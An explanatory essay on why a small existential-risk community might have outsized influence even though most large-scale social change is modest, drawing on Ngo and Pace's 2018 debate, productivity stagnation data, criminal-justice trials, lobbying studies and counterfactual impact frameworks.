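# Why a small group can influence existential risk disproportionately while most large-scale social change is modest

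## What is the puzzle?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The community of researchers, funders and advocates who prioritize such risks is small, but some of its members believe it has a large influence on how the world handles them. That belief is hard to reconcile with the common observation that small groups seldom alter society's course and that most large-scale change comes slowly and from many causes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and philosopher formerly on OpenAI's governance team, held both views. In a 2018 exchange with Ben Pace, he defended the observation but admitted that he did not know how to fit it with his belief.

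### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguished terminal disasters from endurable ones. Death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison are terminal for an individual. A disaster is endurable, however destructive, if people can recover from it or learn to cope. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) gave what has become the standard definition: a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy its potential for desirable development permanently and drastically. A pandemic that killed everyone would fit this definition, but the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions, does not. People could also survive an existential catastrophe; the Alignment Forum's entry on existential risk gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Philosophers still disagree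 about the exact boundary, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains, but an event of this kind would be about as large-scale as an outcome can get.

A small group is a handful to a few thousand people who pursue a common aim and hold a tiny share of society's money, votes or offices. The term covers the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 partly to study existential risk, but not a national government.

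A group's success is what it visibly achieves, while its impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The gap between them depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same thing if the group had not. Suppose a company releases a map service that saves each user an hour a week, and a rival would otherwise have released one that saved fifty minutes. The company's success is the full hour, but its impact is ten minutes because it was mostly replaceable.

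The last term comes from statistics. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme outcomes account for much of the total or the average. Ngo (2018) contrasts wealth with height in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. The richest people have millions of times as much wealth as a person near the middle, but nobody is a hundred times as tall as anybody else. If a billionaire joins ninety-nine people who have $100,000 each, the group's average wealth jumps to about $10 million. If the tallest person alive joins them instead, their average height rises by less than a centimetre.

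### Pace's case

Ngo and Pace met at a public event in Berkeley, California, to debate how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy, work on how governments and companies should handle AI. Ngo was optimistic and Pace pessimistic. They used double crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds if it turned out differently. They did not find one that day, and the more general claims about where impact comes from took shape in later discussions. The record of Pace's side is a summary written by Ngo. Pace edited it somewhat and endorsed the wording of the main claims as broadly accurate, but he did not regard it as the argument he would have written with more time. He also said that he was no expert on policy and had spent at most twenty or thirty hours thinking about it as a career.

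Pace began with the claim that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. The internet lets a few people reach a huge number of others quickly. Startups reach billion-dollar valuations faster than ever, and a few of them account for most of the value. Some global health programmes do far more good than others. Two donors had given more to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, than everyone else combined. Pace added that the changes were often new in kind as well as in size. Google and Wikipedia changed how people look things up, and Facebook changed how they deal with each other and could swing elections. He also credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with leading many people to change their plans for the better. Valuations, user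 numbers and donations measure success, so only a few of these examples, chiefly the health programmes, give much evidence of impact.

Pace concluded from this that people should put serious effort into high-variance strategies, plans with a wide spread of possible results and usually a small chance of a very large one. The reasoning is based on expected value. Suppose a funder can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save ten lives or a research project with a 1% chance of saving five thousand. The project will almost certainly fail, but on average it saves fifty lives (1% of 5,000). A funder who backed a hundred such projects could expect about one to succeed, and it would save five times as many people as a hundred clinics.

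The argument works only if the extreme results are mostly good, as Pace himself said. If the same project also had a 1% chance of killing ten thousand people, its expected value would be a loss of fifty lives. Pace thought the condition holds because most failed projects do nothing. He also thought that people underuse risky plans by default. In his view, their intuitions developed in an environment where nobody had to coordinate millions of others, so they are too averse to risk and respond too weakly to large numbers. He cited the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, as having switched from low-risk giving to "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large wins. He also gave science as an example of an institution that almost nobody was trying to improve on a large scale.

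Pace also argued that AI policy is a poor place to look for big wins or to learn how to find them. He thought governments were too conventional and too slow to reward unusual actions. A person may need many years to reach a position that matters, and by then may have absorbed the incentives of the people around them or specialised in the wrong thing. Elections and news coverage push attention towards the short term, and Pace recalled senior political people telling him of large plans that stalled when public opinion shifted or their party lost power. He added that a master's degree in public policy looks sensible and safe to everyone, so choosing one cannot be evidence that somebody will do a million times more good than the typical person.

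Not everyone in the field shares this view of policy. Rethink Priorities' *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a later review of 77 organisations by Michael Dickens, judges policy advocacy to be neglected. Its reason is that research lowers risk only when governments and AI companies act on it. This is some evidence against Pace, but it is not decisive, since people may neglect an area because it is unpromising.

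### Ngo's replies

Ngo disagreed with all three claims to varying degrees. He granted that success has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, but denied that impact has too, because successful people are often replaceable. He argued that MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook hadn't, and that Yahoo would have stood in for Google. Similarly, in science, Leibniz would have produced what Newton did, and in fact did so independently. The substitutes might have been slightly worse, but if they had been much worse, other competitors would have come along.

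Ngo argues that rewards became so unequal, even though contributions did not, because network effects and global markets turn a small difference in quality into a huge difference in earnings. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, so users gather on whichever product is slightly ahead. Suppose one service is 2% better than its closest rival and ends up with nearly the whole market. Its owners may earn a hundred times what the rival's owners earn, while the world is better off by something like 2%. Somebody who looked only at earnings would mistake their heavy tail for a heavy tail in impact.

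He made the related point that the size of a platform can be a poor guide to what the small group running it could do with it. Facebook's executives depend on the loyalty of their users and have to fear both competitors and antitrust cases. They could perhaps swing a few elections before they were punished, but a few newspaper owners could probably have done that centuries ago. Wikipedia's founders depend on volunteer editors who are committed to impartiality.

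The argument from replaceability relies on individual cases, and a critic can always dispute a case, for example by doubting that MySpace would have turned out much like Facebook. Ngo's other argument is about the total amount of change. He said that the cases that matter are those in which a small group created or significantly boosted a trend, rather than riding one already under way. If such groups were common and powerful, the last fifty years should have contained many transformations, and he thought they had not. He relied on the stagnation thesis of the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Peter Thiel, which holds that technology and living standards in rich countries have advanced slowly since about 1970. The evidence for that thesis is open to dispute, and Ngo soon withdrew the part of his case about information technology.

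Pace could answer that the world has changed little because few people have tried hard to change it by bold means. Ngo partly agreed, but pointed out that entrepreneurs already have strong reasons to try. Many of them build products to reach millions of people before working out how to make money, and they are used to a low chance of success. He therefore expected that somebody had already tried most approaches to large-scale influence.

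On policy, Ngo used Pace's own argument against him. Governments are large and can compel people to obey, so a single new law can be the kind of rare, extreme event that Pace was looking for. Ngo's examples of great achievements from the past half-century were the campaigns against smallpox and polio, space technology and the internet, all driven by governments. He found the fall in poverty across Asia harder to attribute, but said that if any small group deserved credit, it was governments and leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew. The existential-risk community does not run countries as those leaders did, but Ngo hoped that a small group could advise people who do. He cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change comes in a crisis, and that what people then do depends on which ideas are already available.

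The two men also disagreed about what AI safety most lacks. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that most solutions would still need careful oversight, which he gave about even odds of happening. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement it well if someone found it. Ngo also expected advanced AI to arrive later, which would leave more time for policy work to have an effect. Part of their disagreement over policy therefore comes from their views about AI, and it could persist even if they agreed about how much small groups can do.

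### Three claims that do not fit together

Ngo argued that people have probably tried most routes to large-scale influence already. He also thought that, in his own field, a small group was having a large influence on reducing existential risk, and he saw that this seemed to contradict his argument. He wrote that he was "not entirely sure how to resolve this tension", and he offered only a tentative analogy with investors who grow rich on a single insight.

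Three claims make up the tension:

1. Small groups rarely change large-scale outcomes.
2. Whether humanity survives and keeps its potential is a large-scale outcome.
3. A small group is changing that outcome.

Someone can believe all of these claims without contradiction, because "rarely" allows exceptions, but a group that looks like an exception may well not be one. Suppose one small group in a thousand changes a large-scale outcome, and every group that does so looks influential. Suppose one in twenty of the other groups also looks influential, through luck, good publicity or riding a trend. Among a thousand groups, there would then be one real case and about fifty false ones, so a group that looks influential would have about a 2% chance of being so. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real influence is much rarer than the appearance of it. Anyone who believes the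 existential-risk community is an exception needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to the fifty groups that only look influential. Ngo also belonged to the movement he was judging.

Two of the claims are ambiguous. "Small groups rarely change large-scale outcomes" may mean only that the typical group achieves nothing. Pace and Ngo agree on that, since most attempts fail in a heavy-tailed world. Ngo also thinks that even the outliers have mostly been replaceable, and that all the groups together have changed less than their fame suggests. The claim about the existential-risk community's influence is ambiguous because a group can have a large influence on the study of existential risk, the money it attracts and what officials say about it, yet leave the risk itself about where it was. Ngo wrote of influence in the "area" of reducing existential risk, which could mean either. The question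 he asked about Facebook, whether somebody else would have done much the same, applies here too.

The puzzle has three possible resolutions. The general claim about small groups may be overstated, because they have changed large-scale outcomes more often than Ngo allowed. Or the claim may hold for most of social life, but existential risk may be unusual in a way that lets a few people affect it more than they could affect wages or schooling. Or there may be nothing to explain, because people overrate the influence of the existential-risk community, which has had much success but little impact.

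## How modest is large-scale social change?

Ngo's doubts about small groups rest partly on the observation that large-scale social change is modest. This can mean that society as a whole changes slowly, that deliberate attempts to change it have small effects, or that small groups cause little of the change. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Only the claim about who causes change conflicts directly with the belief that a small group is altering existential risk. A few people can cause most of a society's changes even if it changes slowly. A society can also change quickly without anyone planning it, as when millions of families leave farms for cities. A group that prevents a disaster doesn't speed up social change, because it keeps things as they were. Some groups can also be influential even if the typical group has little effect, because a few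 rare successes can account for most of the change.

The pace of change and the record of past interventions are still indirect evidence. Ngo treated the pace as a ceiling, because small groups can't have caused more transformations than occurred. The record of interventions gives a starting expectation for any new group that claims to have found an intervention that works.

### How fast rich countries have changed

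In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had lived off easy gains that it couldn't repeat: cheap land, schooling for large numbers of bright people who had previously had little, and the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The economist Robert Gordon makes the historical case for stagnation at length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, American homes gained electric light, running water, indoor toilets, refrigerators and telephones, and cars replaced horses. A country can make most of these changes only once. Gordon grants that entertainment, communication and computing have advanced quickly since 1970, but food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

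Economists usually test the thesis with labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work, because living standards can't rise for long unless productivity rises too. The table compares Gordon's estimates from *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) with newer official figures from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The two series don't cover exactly the same activities, so small differences between them mean little.

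| Period | Source | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | Gordon | 2.3 | 30 |
| 1972–1996 | Gordon | 1.4 | 50 |
| 1996–2004 | Gordon | 2.5 | 28 |
| 2004–2012 | Gordon | 1.3 | 54 |
| 2007–2019 | The Tribune | 1.5 | 47 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | The Tribune | 2.2 | 32 |

Growth slowed after 1972, but output per hour still rose by 1.4% a year, or about 40% in total, between 1972 and 1996. Ngo's claim that Western living standards had stayed flat or dropped slightly is too strong given these figures, although the typical household gained less than the average because high earners took a growing share of income.

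Some critics of the thesis think the figures leave out much of the progress. Search engines, maps and online videos are usually free to use, so they add very little to measured output. The economist Chad Syverson examined this explanation in 2017 and found the missing value far too small to account for the slowdown. Other critics expect the gains from computing to arrive late, as the gains from electricity did. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories began to install electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and working methods.

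Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offer a possible reason for the slowdown in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by research effort. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace came to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so by their measure research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41.

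If each step forward takes more people than the last, a group of a given size contributes a smaller share of it. A hundred people make up 1% of a field of ten thousand, but only about 0.06% of a field eighteen times as large. But the calculation measures progress in percentages, so it treats going from two thousand transistors to four thousand the same as going from two billion to four billion. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how unequally researchers contribute. And it mostly describes long-established fields, whereas a small, new field may still have easy discoveries left.

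Information technology (IT) is the most obvious exception to the thesis. Ngo addressed it by saying that current IT had not done much for labour productivity by standard measures. A commenter on his post replied that many economists see IT as a major cause of the American productivity revival from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, which is the jump to 2.5% in the table. Ngo then retracted the remark, saying he had probably been thinking of the "productivity paradox" of the 1970s and 1980s, when companies bought computers but productivity growth stayed low, and hadn't known about the later upturn. He also thought the remark was a poor way to make his broader point.

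The retraction weakens Ngo's evidence but doesn't affect most of the stagnation thesis. The commenter thought IT might have raised productivity less than the steam engine did, and the revival lasted only about eight years before growth fell back to its earlier rate.

Productivity is also a narrow measure of how much a society has changed. In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. The figure reached 71% in 2023 and was 68% in 2025. In 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to allow such marriages, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court required every state to allow them. Majority opinion and the law both reversed in less than a working lifetime, but output per hour doesn't measure either change. Ngo's view that Western societies have changed very little in most ways is therefore more plausible for kitchens and roads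 than for moral attitudes. This matters because the existential-risk community works largely through ideas, research and law.

### The latest productivity figures

American productivity has grown faster since Ngo wrote in 2018. The Tribune reported that output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Economists had expected 2.9%, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet* (2026). An annualised rate projects one quarter's growth over a full year, so it fluctuates a lot. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

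Officials also revise these numbers often. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and the bureau later raised it to 2.1%. Annual figures are a safer guide. The bureau now puts growth at 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, close to Gordon's figure for the eight decades before 1972. At that rate it rises 24% in ten years, compared with 16% at the previous business cycle's rate of 1.5%. If the faster growth continues, American productivity will no longer be stagnating by the measure that Gordon and others used. But the revival around 2000 also looked like a lasting change at the time, and it faded after about as many years as the current one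 has lasted.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from AI. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter productivity growth unrevised at 4.9%*, linked a strong quarter in 2025 to a boom in AI spending, at a time when hiring had slowed. But building a data centre adds to national output whether or not the people who later use its computers become more productive. The faster average also dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI tools cannot explain all of it.

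The new figures therefore weaken the claim that society changes slowly, at least for the United States, but they don't show that small groups caused the change. Much of the AI spending comes from some of the world's largest companies. A few researchers may have made that spending possible, but productivity statistics can't show whether others would soon have made the same discoveries.

### What trials of social programmes have found

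Researchers can test a single programme far more rigorously than they can explain how a whole society changes. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign people to the programme or to a comparison group. This makes the groups similar on average, so any later difference between them comes from the programme or from chance. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson reviewed more than fifty years of such trials in criminal justice and concluded that most programmes have little or no lasting effect.

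Her broadest evidence comes from a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. They looked for every English-language trial from the previous half-century that had at least a hundred participants and measured offending. The programmes ranged from counselling and job training to boot camps and intensive probation. Of the 122 trials they found, 29 (24%) showed a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 77 (63%) showed any difference in the hoped-for direction. The true record may well be worse, because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished.

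These results suggest that some of the programmes worked. If all 122 had been useless, chance would have produced only about three significant benefits (2.5% of 122, under the usual threshold). More may have worked than the results show, because some trials were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Stevenson answers that if the programmes generally worked, even trials with a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect should have found one about 40% of the time. That is correct, but it only rules out the view that nearly all of the programmes work. If the trials did have a 40% chance, a success rate of 24% would suggest that somewhat more than half of the programmes had a worthwhile effect. If they had an 80% chance, it would suggest that a little over a quarter did. Unpublished failures would lower both estimates.

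Stevenson's case is stronger where researchers repeated a trial that had first succeeded. In the Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment, random assignment determined whether police officers arrested a suspect or gave advice and ordered the suspect to leave. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over the next six months, and supporters of mandatory arrest laws across the country relied on the result. The US government then paid for six further trials, and only one found a significant benefit. When researchers pooled all seven, arrest had no large or consistent effect.

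Project HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii, followed a similar course. Under ordinary probation, people could break the rules several times before a judge sent them to prison for months. Under HOPE, every violation brought an immediate but mild penalty, such as a day in jail after a failed drug test. The first trial found large falls in drug use and time incarcerated. The idea fitted a popular theory that people respond more to immediate penalties than to distant ones, and it spread to about 160 places in 21 states. Randomised trials at five new sites then found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. In a later trial in Hawaii with the original judge, participants failed fewer drug tests and had fewer arrests on new charges, but they had as many arrests overall and spent as many days in jail as the comparison group.

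A Chicago programme that taught teenagers to slow down before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50%, and its success helped to inspire a White House initiative. Its effects on later groups were close to zero, perhaps because the programme had grown and could no longer find counsellors as good as the first ones. The early results were published in economics' most prestigious journal, while the near-zero results appeared towards the back of an unpublished paper on another topic, so people who follow only the well-known research will overestimate how well such programmes work.

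Some results have held up. Several trials found that summer jobs for teenagers reduce their involvement in crime, although the jobs don't raise later wages or improve schooling. Sending more police to the places with the most crime slightly reduces reported crime there. Children whose families moved to less poor neighbourhoods before they turned thirteen later earned more and were more likely to attend college. Of these benefits, only the last comes close to changing the course of a person's life.

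### Stabilising forces and rare cascades

Stevenson describes this pattern in terms of stabilising forces and cascades. Stabilising forces are the pressures that bring people back to the course they would have followed without an intervention. She compares a person under these pressures to an orange that has been pushed up the side of a large bowl and rolls back down when released. For example, a training scheme may give a former prisoner a temporary job, but when the scheme ends, employers will still be reluctant to hire people with convictions.

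In a cascade, a small change sets off a large and lasting one. For example, a job helps a former prisoner rent a flat, which makes it easier to stay off drugs. The trials suggest that cascades like this are rare. Stevenson acknowledges that these terms restate her finding more abstractly and do not explain it.

She also makes a comparison with driftwood, which the tide carries out to sea while a light breeze hardly disturbs it. In *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, an invited response to her article, Pyle (2023) points out that the two comparisons have different implications. A hard enough push may move the orange out of the bowl to settle somewhere new, but the tide carries the driftwood the same way however hard the breeze blows. Small programmes would usually fail in either kind of world, so their failure doesn't show whether a much larger effort would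 succeed.

Stevenson limits her claim to interventions that researchers can isolate and test, which are usually small. She exempts medicine, where a single drug or vaccine can have large effects in many countries, and direct benefits such as giving food to hungry people. She also makes no claim about sweeping reforms such as the abolition of prisons, because nobody can hold the rest of society constant while such a reform takes place. She does think the pattern extends beyond criminal justice. Development economists once favoured very small loans to poor people, but trials found that the loans did not transform the borrowers' lives.

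This limit matters a great deal for small groups that want to change a whole society. Suppose a campaign persuades a legislature to shorten prison sentences for everyone. The law applies equally to both groups in any trial under way, so comparing them can't measure the campaign's effect. Pyle raises the same difficulty for any programme large enough to affect the comparison group. A trial can therefore miss the kind of influence that the existential-risk community hopes to have.

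Pyle also doubts that the trials can rule out a large effect in one programme in a hundred, let alone one in a thousand, and a simple calculation supports him. If one programme in a hundred had a transformative effect, there would be a 29% chance that none of 122 randomly chosen programmes had one. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be 89%, or 61% with 500 programmes. The trials therefore can't exclude the heavy-tailed world that Pace described, although they make it unreasonable for a new group to assume that its programme is the exception.

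The calculation would be less favourable to Pace if researchers were good at picking the most promising programmes to test, because trials would then be more likely to find a rare success. Pyle is unsure how good they are. For example, other kinds of research suggest that removing lead from old houses is promising, but hardly anyone has run a randomised trial of it, partly for ethical reasons. Political obstacles may also keep some ideas from being tested, since many trials need the cooperation of officials who may prefer things as they are.

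### What Stevenson's critics say

The online magazine Vital City invited about a dozen social scientists to respond to Stevenson. Most of the widely read replies accepted that trials usually find small effects or none, but disagreed about why this is so or how much it matters.

The health economist Sherry Glied, in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, argued that most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate before human trials eventually reach the market. In her view, social policy should do even worse, because drug developers can build on new science, whereas crime is an ancient problem and so are most ideas for dealing with it. The Romans understood that street lighting might deter criminals. If a cheap and powerful remedy existed, someone probably would have adopted it centuries ago.

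This is close to Ngo's argument that entrepreneurs have already tried most routes to large-scale influence. Both arguments apply best to problems that many people have worked on for a long time, and give much less reason for pessimism about problems that are new or that few people have tried to solve.

Glied adds that trials often miss modest benefits because they involve too few people. Early studies of health insurance, including randomised ones, generally found no effect on deaths. Two later studies, one of more than four million people and the other of nearly nine million, found that insurance saved lives. The percentage effect was small, but it amounted to many thousands of lives a year across the United States.

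In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Aaron Chalfin objected to Stevenson's standard of success. Small improvements can build on each other, so a reform may be worthwhile even if it transforms nothing by itself. If twenty separate measures each cut crime by 5%, together they would cut it by about 64%. New York had more than 2,000 murders in 1990 and fewer than 300 in 2018, while Chicago's murder rate, which started out similar, later returned almost to its peak. Chalfin thinks public policy may have played an important part in this difference, though he doesn't claim to know what caused it.

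The contrast between the cities shows that a large social outcome can change a great deal within a generation, even though most tested programmes do little. It doesn't show that any small group caused the change. Many modest measures by the police, charities and city government could together have produced the same fall, in which case each person involved would deserve only a small part of the credit.

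Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig also defended gradual reform. According to the blog Conversable Economist, they pointed to the slow spread of compulsory schooling and warned that "bold and broad" reforms usually have little evidence behind them. Stevenson, who describes people attempting systemic reform as flying half-blind, would agree about the lack of evidence. The trials therefore give a small group reason to doubt small programmes, but no reason to trust ambitious ones.

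### How often lobbying changes policy

A small group that wants to reduce existential risk is more likely to seek a policy change than to run a programme for individuals. The most extensive evidence on how often such efforts succeed comes from the United States. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues set out to study typical lobbying, because earlier research had often concentrated on famous but unrepresentative fights.

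They sampled organisations from mandatory federal lobbying reports, with the most active organisations the most likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the fees that clinical social workers receive in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 2,221 important advocates and 214 sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same result on an issue. They then followed the issues for about four years.

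About 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. Opponents can block a proposal at many points, and most proposals never get enough attention to reach a decision.

When policy did change, it tended to change significantly. Baumgartner and the political scientist Bryan Jones had earlier described this pattern as punctuated equilibrium, in which a policy stays almost fixed for years and then shifts suddenly. Part of their explanation is that officials can attend to only a few problems at a time. A policy may become badly out of date while they attend to others, so it needs large changes by the time they return to it. A policy can therefore change very little in a typical year and still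 look completely different after a few decades.

Four years is also a short time in politics. The Progressive Policy Institute noted that the researchers saw change on significantly more issues after four years than after two, and suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% over a longer period. If 40% of the remaining issues changed in every four-year period, about 92% would have changed after twenty years. The real figure would probably be lower, since the issues that remain longest are likely the hardest to change. Even so, we can't infer much about how policies change over a generation from the fact that most stay the same for four years.

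Money predicted the winner poorly. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to *Lobbying and Policy Change*. "We were all shocked," Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university magazine. One reason for the weak link is that each side tends to attract a mixture of allies. These coalitions more or less even out the two sides' resources, according to Miller-McCune's *K Street and the Status Quo* (2010). Another reason is that existing policy already reflects the past victories of powerful groups, which then need only to defend what they have.

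Money can still matter. The Cato Institute's review of the book noted that money secures a place in the contest, and that the problems of the poor rarely get onto the agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cited research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do influence which policies governments adopt. A few established groups can have real influence even if the total spending on each side is a poor predictor of who will win.

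These results are mildly encouraging for a small group. It needs enough money to take part, but it can win against richer opponents, especially if it has allies in office. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. The odds are better still if the group wants to keep a good policy in place. A group that wants a new policy will probably fail over a few years, but if it succeeds, the change may be large.

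The study can't show how much of the change was due to small groups, because it recorded which side got its way but not which advocates made the difference. Each issue had about 23 important advocates on average, and when a policy changed, everyone on the winning side could claim success, including those whose absence would have made no difference.

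## How can we tell whether a small group made the difference?

Finding out which members of a winning side mattered requires working out what would have happened without each of them. Historians and economists have to estimate this from indirect evidence, because nobody can run a randomised trial on a country's history.

Researchers can compare the trend before the group began with the trend afterwards. If support for a reform was rising by two points a year before a campaign and rose at the same rate during it, the campaign probably did little for public support. They can also check whether similar places that the group never reached changed anyway, and whether other people were close to achieving the same thing. The best evidence comes from accidents, such as a president's heart attack, that remove someone at a time unrelated to the outcome being studied. Even good comparisons can mislead,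 because one place may influence another. If neighbouring countries copied a law from the first country to pass it, the law will seem to have been coming anyway, even though the original campaign helped cause it in all of them.

### Four grades of influence

Ngo distinguished groups that create or boost a trend from groups that ride one. Boosting can be divided further into hastening and strengthening. A group rides a trend if, without the group, the same change would have happened at the same time. It hastens the trend if the change would have happened later, strengthens it if the change would have been weaker, and creates it if the change would never have happened.

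Suppose an industrial chemical kills 1,000 people a year. A small group campaigns for a ban, which passes in 2030 and prevents all of these deaths. Without a ban, manufacturers would have used the chemical until 2080, when a cheaper substitute would have replaced it. The ban saves 50,000 lives (1,000 a year for fifty years). The group's campaign succeeded in any case, but how many of those lives it saved depends on what would have happened without the campaign.

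| Grade of influence | What would have happened without the group | Lives saved because of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Riding | The same ban in 2030 | 0 |
| Hastening | The same ban in 2035 | 5,000 |
| Strengthening | A weaker ban in 2030, saving 700 lives a year | 15,000 |
| Creating | No ban | 50,000 |

The visible result is identical in all four cases, so nobody could tell them apart by studying the ban alone.

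The longer a change lasts, the greater the difference between creating it and hastening it. If manufacturers would otherwise have used the chemical until 2530, a group that created the ban would save 500,000 lives, but a group that brought the ban forward by five years would save only 5,000. Before crediting a group with a permanent improvement, we should therefore check whether the improvement would have happened later without it.

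Speeding up a change can matter as much as causing it when the change is needed by a deadline. Suppose a campaign gets a city to finish its flood barrier in 2030 instead of 2035, and a flood in 2032 would have destroyed the city without the barrier. The campaign saved the city, even though it only sped up the barrier's completion by five years.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for comparisons like these. William MacAskill, a philosopher, had already used the idea informally in his book *What We Owe the Future*. The formula splits the value of an event into three factors. Let V be the total value that some feature of the world, such as a law, contributes if the event happens, and let T be how long the feature lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event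 makes to V and T. Then:

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per year during the extra time.
- Persistence = T, the total time the feature lasts.
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of that time that depends on the event.

When the three are multiplied together, ΔT and T cancel out and leave ΔV, the event's impact:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

If the group brought the ban forward by five years, the ban lasts fifty years instead of forty-five, so its contingency is 5/50, or 0.1. Its impact is 1,000 lives a year × 50 years × 0.1 = 5,000 lives. If the ban would never have come without the group, its contingency is 1 and its impact is 50,000 lives. If the ban mattered for five hundred years, the impact of hastening it by five years would still be 5,000 lives, because its persistence would be ten times as high but its contingency only a tenth as high.

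The formula is true by definition, so we can't use it to find out what would have happened without the group. It is useful because it separates questions that people tend to treat as one. A campaign may have excellent evidence that its law saves lives and good reason to expect the law to last, but only a guess about whether the law would have passed anyway.

This version doesn't work for strengthening a ban. A weaker ban would have lasted just as long, so ΔT is zero and calculating significance would require dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues' alternative defines significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V, the share of the total value that depends on the event. For the strengthened ban, this gives 1,000 × 50 × 0.3 = 15,000 lives.

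People rarely know which grade of influence a group had. Suppose an analyst thinks that, without the group, the ban had an 80% chance of coming in 2035 and a 20% chance of never coming. The group's expected impact is then 14,000 lives (80% of 5,000 plus 20% of 50,000), and 10,000 of those come from the 20% chance. If the analyst lowers that chance to 10%, the estimate falls to 9,500. An estimate of a group's impact can therefore depend mainly on a small probability that is very hard to check.

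MacAskill and colleagues also point out that multiplying the average of each factor can give the wrong answer. Suppose a new law will save 1,000 lives a year, and it is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. If it is popular, it will last ninety years, but it would have passed at the same time without the group. If it is unpopular, it would never have passed without the group, but a later government will repeal it after ten years. The average persistence is fifty years and the average contingency is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 25,000 lives saved. The correct figure is 5,000, because the group has a 50% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 50% chance of making no difference. This problem is probably common in politics, because a change that nobody else wanted is more likely to have been caused by the group but less likely to last.

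### What simultaneous discovery shows

Inventions provide unusually direct evidence about whether an outcome depended on particular people. If two people independently invent the same thing, the world would have had it even if one of them had not. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) relies largely on a list of 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists Newton and Leibniz among its famous examples, along with Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace, who each developed a theory of evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their patent papers for the telephone at almost the same time.

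The sociologist Robert Merton discussed why this happens in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He described the view that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) considers a stronger version, in which inventions would appear in much the same order if history ran again. That would make inventors more or less interchangeable, and Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found they were when he analysed Ogburn and Thomas's list.

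However, a list of discoveries that several people made independently doesn't show how common such coincidences are. Suppose a thousand researchers each choose at random from a thousand possible discoveries and make the one they choose. On average, about 264 discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 368 would have only one, and 368 would have none. The 264 shared discoveries would make a long list, but 58% of the discoveries that somebody made would have been missing if their only discoverer had chosen differently.

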